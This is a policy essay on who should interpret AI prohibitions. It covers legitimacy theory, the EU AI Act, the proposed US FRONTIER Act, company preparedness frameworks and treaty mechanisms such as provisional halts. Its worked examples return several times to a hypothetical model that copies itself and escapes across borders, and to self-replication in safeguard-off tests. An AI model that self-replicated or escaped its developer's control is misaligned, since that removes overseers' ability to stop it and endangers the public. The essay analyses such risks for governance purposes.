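AI regulators have no record of catastrophic releases they could use to estimate their error rates, so nobody can yet prove that one interpreter would make fewer mistakes than several. A government would need some other reason to agree to obey a final interpreter. Political theorists discuss such reasons under the heading of legitimacy, the right to make decisions that others should follow even when they disagree.

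### Participation, results and consent

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, described two sources of legitimacy in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Input legitimacy comes from participation, when decisions reflect what the people bound by them want. Output legitimacy comes from results, when decisions solve those people's problems. An interpreter of AI prohibitions could easily have one without the other. A conference of every UN member might lack output legitimacy because it misreads test reports. A panel of skilled engineers might avoid that mistake but lack input legitimacy if it answers only to two companies.

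Lawyers often base legitimacy on consent instead, since a state that signs a treaty agrees to be bound by it. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue that consent isn't enough, because many governments don't represent their people and a weak state may have no real alternative to signing. They want democratic states to keep consenting to an institution, but they say it must also respect basic human rights, achieve something that feasible alternatives wouldn't, and follow its own procedures and goals. Outsiders must also have enough information to challenge what it does.

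These conditions don't determine the number of interpreters. A world court that published its reasons could meet them, and so could three national regulators that answered one another's objections. The comparison with feasible alternatives probably matters most for AI, because a final interpreter that two superpowers ignore may achieve less than several regulators they obey.

### When a state rejects the interpreter

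Buchanan and Keohane also distinguish having the right to rule from being widely believed to have it. The belief matters in practice because a state that rejects an interpreter's authority can leave the treaty, hide what it is doing or ignore its rulings.

Japan's dispute over whaling shows how this can happen. The whaling convention lets governments permit the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research", and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme didn't fit that exception. Japan ended the programme, but in 2015 it excluded disputes over marine life from the court's jurisdiction and sent its ships back to the Antarctic under a new research plan. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission, stopped Antarctic whaling and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Japan had been a member of the commission for more than sixty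 years, but having a vote hadn't made it accept the majority's view.

A state that left an AI treaty could take its developers with it. Suppose a final interpreter wrongly permits 10% of the dangerous systems it examines, but a share $r$ of all dangerous systems comes from developers who reject it and release them unexamined. The share of dangerous systems that get out is then

$$0.1(1-r) + r.$$

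A less accurate interpreter that wrongly permitted 20% but that everyone obeyed would do better whenever $r$ was above one ninth. So giving up some accuracy for acceptance can be worthwhile, but only if acceptance leads to obedience.

The evidence on whether legitimacy makes states comply is thin. Tyler (1990), in *Why People Obey the Law*, surveyed Chicago residents and found that those who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law. But these were individuals describing their own conduct, and governments may behave differently. Sommerer and colleagues (2022), in *Global Legitimacy Crises*, studied public challenges to 32 international organisations between 1985 and 2020 and found that a legitimacy crisis could weaken or strengthen an organisation, depending partly on who was criticising it. They measured the organisations' capacity, not whether states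 complied. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because states may both respect and obey a body simply because it requires little of them.

### The pluralist case for AI

The best argument for several interpreters of AI prohibitions starts from the fact that governments fear different things. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries had resisted talk of AI safety in those negotiations. They suspected that it would become a way to deny them the technology, and they compared it to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Dwan thinks governments have since moved closer together on safety. Still, a country that expects to lose access will tend to see a strict reading of a prohibition as a threat to its development, while one that fears a runaway model will tend to see it as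 protection.

Countries also differ widely in their capacity to judge AI systems. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, cited a count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. These teams handle problems such as cybersecurity breaches, so the figures are only a rough guide to which countries could test a model.

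This inequality only partly supports the pluralists' case. If a hundred governments each have the right to interpret a prohibition but only a few can run tests, most will copy someone else's results, along with any errors. The shortage of testers is a better argument for a common testing service than for more interpreters.

Pluralists have a stronger argument when it comes to language. According to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*, Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African and Caribbean creole ones. A central laboratory that looked for jailbreaks only in English and Chinese might miss one that works in Haitian Creole.

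Pluralists also worry about who would control a central body. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Geneva in July 2026 that most countries "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures", L'Orient Today reported. He later said that 111 of the countries at that meeting had never taken part in a discussion of AI before (Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*). A final interpreter would need models to test and experts to test them, and the developers have most of both. Its staff might therefore depend on a handful of companies for information, even if every state had an equal vote on its board.

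### What Mottley, Guterres and Gill want

The leaders at the Bridgetown summit could easily be taken for pluralists. According to Noroeste, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained there that small states often get no chance to contribute their perspective to the rules that affect them. Gill told Goldberg before the summit that the UN wanted to make national approaches stronger and more compatible "without imposing a single model", and that the countries most exposed to a problem should help shape the decisions about it.

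But all three also want common rules. Mottley told the General Assembly in 2025 that countries of different sizes could survive only under a rules-based system (UN News' *Prime Minister of Barbados calls for defence of rules-based world order* (2025)). Gill says countries could share terminology, comparable evaluations and safeguards that outsiders can verify, among other things. Guterres called for "a common foundation for AI safety", according to the news agency dpa-AFX, and said at the summit that solutions must be "as borderless as the risks we face" (Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*).

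They are mostly asking for a say in what the rules contain, which a small state could have under one interpreter or several. Their proposals don't settle who would make the final decision when two governments read the same rule differently.

### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, trust each other too little for either to accept an interpreter that the other could dominate. In September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the United States couldn't verify whether China kept any promise about AI, and Trump argued that regulation would help China overtake America. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, spoke of a growing need for cooperation (Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026)).

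Each country has also built its own group of partners. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, while the American-led Pax Silica had 24, and only Kazakhstan had joined both, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*. Pax Silica deals with supply chains for chips, minerals and energy, and only the Chinese organisation deals with rules for AI, so the two aren't yet rival interpreters. But if the Chinese organisation began ruling on which models are dangerous, few of America's partners would be members who could object.

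CNA's *US-China AI race* quotes Alvin Graylin of Stanford, who thinks neither the US nor the Chinese government wants the most powerful capabilities to reach rogue actors. Both might therefore accept a prohibition on helping terrorists build weapons, but they probably wouldn't accept a general limit on model capabilities. After the two presidents met in September, a commentator in The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* concluded that neither intended to slow down and that everyone else was outside the conversation.

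Any theory of legitimacy faces an awkward problem here. An interpreter needs acceptance from the US and Chinese governments to be effective, but it owes a justification to everyone a mistake could harm, and most of those people live in other countries.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on what the other countries have prohibited for themselves. It covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, from Britain, Japan and India to Kenya, Peru and the United Arab Emirates. None hosts a company that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, the threshold California uses to define frontier models. The researchers chose the sample for regional spread and for the languages they could read, so it isn't random.

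They searched official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026 and found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. They coded each prohibition by whether it targets what a system can do (capability), what someone does with it (use) or the harm that results (outcome). They also recorded whether the text named any way of detecting a breach. They counted a gap as a finding only after completing a predefined search.

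Of the 127 prohibitions identified, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. A regulator can test for a capability before release, but usually can't enforce a ban on a use until someone has broken it. In practice, this puts most of these jurisdictions closer to interpreter C, which waits for a real occurrence, than to A, which tests what the model can do with its safeguards off.

The prohibitions poorly match the catastrophic risks in the red-lines debate. About 43% fall within the six areas on which the Global Call's workshops converged, and 54% fall within a broader list from the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI policy. But these are mostly about manipulation, children's safety and human rights. Only one prohibition covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyber capabilities. Loss of control is somewhat better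 covered, although nearly three quarters of the prohibitions on it come from the Emirates. The Emirati minister at Bridgetown spoke mainly about languages, culture and heritage, so a government's speeches can be a poor guide to its written prohibitions.

Even the jurisdictions that address loss of control do so in very different ways.

| Source | How it addresses loss of control |
|---|---|
| Emirati ethics principles | AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive humans |
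| New South Wales assessment framework | Limits on self-replication, and real-time kill switches |
| India's governance guidelines | Critical autonomous actions need human approval |
| EU code of practice | A process under which a developer must not proceed |

These sources share no threshold or trigger. None of the 127 prohibitions defines a capability level at which it takes effect, and 56% include nothing about how anyone would notice a breach.

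Schwab and colleagues attribute this variety to existing law. Prohibitions are common where governments could build on criminal law or online safety law, and rare where they had nothing to build on. This is probably a better explanation than the one pluralists could offer, that states fear different things. Brazil's lack of a rule on biological weapons doesn't mean that it is unconcerned about them. The count would include an ordinary law against such weapons only if the law explicitly covered AI, and the researchers excluded defence and national security.

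The comparison covers texts, not what regulators do with them. One author also works for The Future Society, which helps run the Global Call and so has an interest in showing that national rules are inadequate. Other researchers can request the records of individual provisions to check the coding.

All of this concerns different rules under the first section's test, so it isn't direct evidence about several interpreters of one rule. It does weaken one pluralist objection, that a common prohibition would override choices communities have already made, because these twenty jurisdictions have made few AI-specific choices about the most catastrophic risks.

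The study also supports the worry about capacity. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit and can't make the companies change them. These bodies can advise an interpreter, but most couldn't yet serve as one.

### People who had no voice in the reading

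Suppose B permits a model that can copy itself, and a copy escapes into A's territory. Unlike B's citizens, who could at least vote against the government that appointed the regulator, A's citizens had no say in the ruling and may not have heard of it until the copy arrived. Krisch's argument from public autonomy therefore counts against B's right to decide alone. Guterres complained in Geneva of an experiment on "our own societies — without a plan and without consent" (Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). A lenient interpreter of a safety-critical prohibition also runs such an experiment on other people's societies.

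A pluralist can point out that A's citizens didn't choose the final interpreter either. But they could have a say in it through the treaty that set it up, and they have no say in B's regulator.

Legitimacy doesn't necessarily require a final interpreter. A final interpreter who adopted B's reading would expose people everywhere to the same mistake. Their interest is in not having the loosest reading imposed on them, and a common minimum or a right of refusal could also protect that interest.

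Giving everyone a right of refusal, however, would block far too many safe systems. If each of the UN's 193 members could block a release, and each independently refused just 1% of safe systems by mistake, about 86% of safe systems would be blocked. A country that hoped to use a model to forecast hurricanes could lose it because of a regulator on another continent, which is close to what developing countries feared in the negotiations that Dwan described. The people exposed to a harm may also be the people who most need the benefit, which could justify letting each country decide about an ordinary product. They have more reason to accept a common rule when the prohibition is safety-critical, because a country can usually obtain a useful model later but can't undo a catastrophe.

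### Many authors, one interpreter

As a compromise, many states could write and revise the prohibition while a single body applies it. This would give small states a voice without giving each of 193 states a veto over every release. It would also help with the scarcity of testers, because one body could collect test results from many countries and languages before ruling.

The compromise works only if the rule's authors settle the difficult questions themselves. If they wrote only "able to copy itself", the interpreter would have to choose between A's reading and B's. That choice determines how much risk everyone bears, so the interpreter would be making the rule while appearing only to apply it. The authors should make that choice and leave the interpreter to judge whether a particular model passed. Some questions will be hard to assign to either. For example, how long specialists should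 spend attacking a model depends partly on engineering and partly on how much danger people will tolerate.

Revision also has to be quick enough to matter. The parties to the chemical weapons convention took 19 years to respond to the deaths in the Moscow theatre. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a better procedure. If its parties can't reach consensus, they can tighten the limits on substances they already control by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds even those who voted against it. The vote must include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries taking part, so neither group can impose a change on the other.

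An AI treaty could copy this by requiring separate majorities among the states that host frontier developers and among those that don't. But if the first group contains only the United States and China, a majority means both of them, so either could block any change. They might never join without that power, but they could use it to stop a loose rule from being tightened, however fairly a single interpreter applied it.

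## What happens where AI rules already have several interpreters?

The European Union already has a version of this compromise. Its governments and parliament adopted the AI Act together in 2024. A single body applies the Act's rules for the most capable models, and national authorities apply most of the rest. In the United States, Congress and the states are still fighting over a similar division. In both places, companies are the first to decide whether their own models have crossed a legal limit.

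### How the EU divides the work

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including social scoring and manipulation that causes significant harm. National authorities enforce these bans and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to interpret Article 5. The guidelines aren't binding, and in them the Commission acknowledged that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

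The bans therefore have a final interpreter and aren't strictly an example of interpretive pluralism. But the court normally rules only after a national court sends it a question, and its answer usually takes more than a year. Until then, 27 countries can act on different readings. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the fines six months later, so few disputes can have reached the court yet.

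Hungary shows how a dispute could start. In March 2025 its parliament let the police use facial recognition on people suspected of minor offences, including attending a banned Pride march. Article 5 allows police to use "real-time" facial recognition in public only for a few serious purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person. Civil liberties groups argued that Hungary's law breached the ban. Whether it does depends partly on how quickly the police match the images, because the Act counts a short delay as real time but doesn't define "short".

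The Act also has a procedure for when one country reads a ban strictly. If a national authority restricts a system for breaching Article 5 and the problem extends beyond its borders, the authority must notify the Commission and the other countries. If nobody objects within 30 days, the restriction counts as justified and the other countries must act too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides within 60 days of the notification. One country's restriction can therefore extend across the EU. A country that reads a ban loosely and takes no action doesn't trigger this procedure, but other countries can still restrict the system in their own markets.

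The EU's older data protection regulation gives a better idea of how such differences work out. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. Authorities elsewhere in the EU were applying the same regulation and issued no such order. OpenAI added privacy information and an age check, and the service returned after about four weeks. This supports the pluralists, since one strict authority obtained changes that the others hadn't demanded. But it was acceptable to act after the product was already on sale because the harm Italy feared was not catastrophic.

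The Act centralises enforcement of its rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which are the rules closest to catastrophic risk, and disperses enforcement of the rest. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations to train it. Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the rules for these models. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. The accompanying code of practice covers loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and help with weapons of mass destruction.

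The Act's preamble gives a practical reason for this, to make the best use of centralised expertise, so it isn't clearly an endorsement of the constitutionalists' view. Staffing one office with people who can test these models is easier than staffing 27. The AI Office also has few prohibitions to interpret, because the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't list abilities that a model must never have. If the Office wrongly concluded that a developer had done enough, no national authority could enforce these rules in its place.

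The amending law, known as the Omnibus and in force since 27 July 2026, left this basic division in place. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. These changes matter to many people, but they concern harms well short of catastrophe.

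### From a ten-year freeze to a federal floor

American federal law can override, or preempt, state law. In 2025 a budget bill included a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the freeze because they wanted to keep the power to protect their residents. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The administration then tried to restrain the states without a statute. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which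 federal law would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflicted with it.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But states sometimes gave way before a court had settled the question. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, and EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The governor had doubts about the original law from the start, so the lawsuits may not be the only reason for the change.

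A Utah bill would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House told the senate's majority leader that it was "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). An interpreter without final authority can apparently still discourage others from making strict rules.

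Meanwhile, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were looking for a compromise. They published a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Trahan outlined a rewrite on 19 November.

| Proposal | State laws that would give way | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | AI laws in general | Ten years |
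| Draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers to disclose, undergo audits or report incidents, where catastrophic risk is involved | No end date |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Not settled until the text appears |

eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* quotes the wording of the June draft. In response to that draft, 203 state legislators wrote to Congress against the freeze. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among them.

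### What the bill's first version takes from the states

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas in the table. States could still regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws that don't target AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office explains that the clause is aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

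A court would have a lot to interpret. California's law was already in force when the sponsors introduced the bill, so California could argue that its obligations aren't "new", though the sponsors evidently thought the word covered those obligations. It is also unclear whether a state could ban the release of a model that copies itself. The clause covers any requirement that a developer obtain outside approval before release, so a state licence would probably be invalid. But a flat ban requires no disclosure, audit or report, and it doesn't obviously fall within the three areas.

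The clause could also leave gaps in regulation. The bill's federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, while its limits on the states protect anyone who builds an AI model. If a model below that threshold turned out to be dangerous, federal law might not require a safety report from its developer, and states might be unable to require one. The new official in charge of the rules could raise the threshold but not lower it. This fits poorly with the bill's instruction to account for improvements in algorithms, which let developers build a given ability with less computing.

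A developer could also escape a state's rules months before the federal ones applied. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that preemption would begin immediately, while the federal system of private inspectors would take years to set up. The bill gives large developers up to a year just to publish a safety framework.

### One official who can stop a model

The bill would let developers release a model without anyone's permission, but Section 8 would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The ways a model could do so include escaping its developer's control. No other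 federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on this ground.

The Secretary seems to be a final interpreter, but one with more power to permit a model than to stop it. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The Secretary would therefore have to act repeatedly to stop a model, as Frances Kelsey did to block thalidomide.

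The rules on appeals lean the same way. A developer can challenge an order in court, but the bill provides no way for people who fear an AI system to challenge the Secretary's decision not to issue one. As in the earlier model, letting only developers appeal would increase the number of dangerous systems that pass. The increase would probably be smaller under the bill, because a judge couldn't decide the case afresh and could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

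More people would watch for breaches than could stop a release. The largest developers would each have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation, which would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could sue developers who broke the disclosure and verification rules. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended a similar scheme in the June draft as one standard with many enforcers, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". That defence is fair when applied to enforcing those rules. But if the Secretary ignored an alert, neither the verification organisation nor a state could issue the emergency order instead.

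The verification organisations would be interpreters of a sort, because each would propose its own tests for whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Each developer would hire its own verification organisation and so could look for a lenient one, although federal licensing and conflict-of-interest rules would limit this. The bill treats a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, so the standard is not an AI red line.

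### Who decides that a state law is more protective?

Trahan's rewrite would make the federal law a minimum standard, overriding only state laws that protect people less. It would also require more incident reports and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

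As of 29 November, Trahan had published only a summary, though Targeted News Service reported her promise that the full text would follow. The version before the House was still the one from July, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as referred to committee the day it was introduced. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

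Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide whether a state law is "more protective", which may be the most important question about the rewrite. Some comparisons are easy. A one-day deadline for reporting an incident is stricter than a 15-day deadline. Others depend on which danger worries one most. Suppose federal law required an outside audit of tests with a model's safeguards on, and a state required tests with the safeguards off but let the developer's own staff run them. The state law would protect people better against thieves who strip out the safeguards, while the federal law would protect them better against careless testers. Similarly, a state law that made developers publish every failed test would inform the public but might also help attackers.

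A court could compare the two laws rule by rule, in which case the developer might have to do both sets of tests. Or it could compare them as a whole and strike down the state law. If Congress doesn't name anyone to make the comparison, federal judges will make it when a developer sues, and the Supreme Court will have the last word. The state legislators who opposed the June freeze predicted that the industry would use that clause in court against state laws, and an undefined floor would give the industry another opportunity to challenge them.

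Congress could give the decision to an agency instead. Trahan's office compared the June draft to the Clean Air Act, under which the Environmental Protection Agency decides whether California may keep its own car emission standards. The agency withdrew its permission in 2019 and restored it in 2022, after a change of president. An AI agency could reverse itself in the same way, and a state's strict rule is of little use if it is suspended when a developer releases a dangerous model.

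### What each side would centralise

The industry's main argument is about cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel in Washington on 1 December that the goal was a harmonised national approach, not preemption for its own sake. He pointed to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use for those checks, and he warned that small businesses might leave states with burdensome rules (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

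CCIA's chief economist counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Even if the estimate were right, it would be of little use in judging rules on catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties fall on developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and these companies can afford the legal work of reading three state laws.

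EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. He argued on the same panel that if federal law were strong enough, courts could deal with direct conflicts case by case, with little need for broad preemption. Another advocacy group, Public Knowledge, came to support the July bill after its sponsors narrowed the preemption clause to catastrophic risk, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The group had mainly been worried about the states' authority over matters like privacy and child safety.

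Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, made Brandeis's argument, calling the states "laboratories of democracy", and opposed a long freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". But according to Keith, he would leave only children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and give the federal government the catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His bill dealt with those risks, so he presumably saw state laws on them as a substitute until Congress acted.

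This is good evidence that one can defend having several interpreters in general and still want a central one for catastrophes. It is less clear that the central interpreter should be the only one. Fiefia said the federal government should address such risks, which it could do by setting a minimum standard that states could exceed. If Congress preempts state rules but writes weak ones of its own, centralisation will loosen the prohibition everywhere. None of the three panellists was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

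### Companies as their own interpreters

These disputes can't yet show which arrangement is better at stopping dangerous models. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, and the FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. The state laws it targets are mostly about disclosure, so they don't show how rival authorities would interpret a ban. Companies have been applying their own limits since 2023, to risks much closer to catastrophe.

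The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches the lower level, High, if it could make existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal group advises on these judgements, the company's leaders make them, and a board committee oversees the process.

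OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI in effect classified the model under A's reading, based on what it could do without restraint, and permitted its release under B's reading, based on what users would receive. Combining the readings may be sensible, but one company chose both, ran many of the tests and stood to profit from the release.

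Anthropic also makes fine distinctions about its own models. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model had not crossed the company's higher threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Another interpreter with the same results might have disagreed about how much help with a novel weapon is enough to cross that threshold.

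Legislators have partly accepted this arrangement. The FRONTIER Act would require each large developer to set its own risk thresholds and hire an auditor to check every year whether it had followed its own framework. The government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, but each developer would still choose much of the standard it was audited against.

Both companies also make their limits depend on what other developers do. Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. It dropped that promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set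 the pace. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk.

Anthropic has a point, because one company's pause doesn't stop another's release. This is the same problem A faces when B has already permitted a model. But a second dangerous model usually adds risk even when a first one exists, because it gives thieves another target and may fail in a different way. A prohibition with an exception for competition is also no longer a red line. And if every developer may loosen its limits because another has done so, the least careful developer can end up setting the limits for all the others.

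## Which arrangements stop the loosest reading from prevailing?

A lenient interpreter can set the limit for everyone, much as a careless developer can. If B permits a model that can copy itself, A can still keep it off A's own market, but that removes only the danger from use in A's territory. Suppose worldwide use carries a 5% chance that a copy escapes, and a fifth of the users live under A. If the risk is roughly proportional to use, A's ban lowers that chance only to about 4%, while A's people give up all of the model's benefits. If the more likely danger is that thieves take the model's files from the developer's servers in B's territory, A's ban does nothing to reduce it.

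A's stricter reading therefore protects A's people only if it also changes what happens in B's territory. Five arrangements might achieve this, but any of them could fail if interpreters abuse their vetoes, nobody can reach a decision, a company or government captures whoever decides, or a powerful state never joins.

### A floor with stricter readings allowed

The parties to a treaty agree on a minimum standard, and each interpreter applies it in its own territory. If two interpreters disagree about anything above that minimum, each ruling holds where it was made, so the developer can release the model wherever the reading is loosest.

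The appeal of a floor is mostly political. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres, speaking at Bridgetown, warned of a race to the bottom on safety standards but didn't assume that one model would fit every country. A floor addresses that risk without requiring uniform rules or giving any interpreter a veto over releases elsewhere.

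Suppose the floor requires specialists to attack the model for a month with its safeguards on. B can no longer rely on 400 ordinary attempts, and C can no longer wait for the first real occurrence. If the specialists find a jailbreak, all three interpreters must ban the model; otherwise, B and C will permit it. A can still object that the model copied itself in 12 of 40 attempts without safeguards, but the objection counts only in A's territory. The freedom to exceed the floor gives little protection against a danger that crosses borders, so A needs the floor to require the test without safeguards too.

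The other parties may refuse. If the treaty needs everyone's consent, the least willing state decides how high the floor is and can later stop the others from raising it. Developers also have good reason to focus their lobbying on the drafting, since a low floor lets them look for a lenient interpreter. B could comply in name only by calling its junior staff specialists. Precise terms, such as a minimum number of hours and full access to the model's files, would make that harder. The floor would not bind a state outside the treaty.

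### A halt that any interpreter can trigger

A treaty could instead let any recognised interpreter stop a release temporarily, until a separate body rules on whether the stop should continue. A could halt the release in B's territory on the day it saw the record of 12 copies. B would have to wait for the ruling, but wouldn't have to agree with A about the word "able". If A turned out to be wrong, the developer would lose some months of sales.

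The law of the sea has something similar. Under Article 290 of the UN convention, a court can order provisional measures before its final decision, either to preserve the parties' rights or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. Nigel Bankes, a Canadian law professor, describes this kind of power as a standard part of any court's jurisdiction. If the arbitrators haven't yet taken office and the parties can't agree on another court within two weeks, the request goes to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg. ITLOS ruled on such a request in 2001, when it refused to stop the MOX plant.

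Two years before that refusal, the same tribunal had granted a request by Australia and New Zealand to stop Japan's "experimental fishing" for southern bluefin tuna. All three countries fished for the tuna and had agreed on national catch limits through a joint commission. Japan ran a pilot programme in 1998 and began a larger one in June 1999, with more planned for the next two years. It argued that the extra catch would not further endanger the tuna and would show more reliably whether the stock could recover. Australia and New Zealand replied that the fishing could endanger the stock's existence, and they filed their request on 30 July 1999.

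Australia, Japan and New Zealand agreed that the southern bluefin tuna stock was at its lowest level in history, but they disagreed about what to do. The judges admitted that they couldn't conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but they still ordered catch limits on 27 August, calling for "prudence and caution", according to ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999). They voted 18 to 4 to hold Australia to 5,265 tonnes a year, Japan to 6,065 and New Zealand to 420, the limits the three had last agreed. They also voted 20 to 2 to ban experimental catches above those limits unless the other two countries consented, according to ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases (Provisional Measures)* (1999).

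The order applied to the countries that had complained as well as to Japan. Judge Vukas, who dissented, doubted that the matter was urgent, partly because Australia and New Zealand had not offered to restrain their own fishing. An AI treaty could turn his objection into a rule: a government could halt a foreign model only if it held its own developers' models to the same test. A government wanting to delay a foreign competitor would have to delay its own companies too.

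### What the tuna case leaves unsolved

The tribunal took 28 days to make the order. Japan had already promised to end that year's experiment by 31 August, four days later, so the order mattered mainly for the following seasons. The delay did limited damage because the judges could count the fish already caught against Japan's limits for 1999 and 2000. Tighter limits later can't make up for an escaped AI model, so an AI halt has to take effect as soon as an interpreter triggers it, with the hearing afterwards.

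In August 2000 the arbitrators decided that they had no jurisdiction and cancelled the order, without ruling on whether the experiment was lawful. The limits had by then been in force for almost a year, though the judges who imposed them had found only that the arbitrators appeared to have jurisdiction. States can evidently accept a halt before they know who has the final say, although Japan may not have kept to these limits. Reviews in 2006 suggested that its fleet had for years caught much more tuna than it reported. An AI halt would likewise need someone who could check that the developer had stopped.

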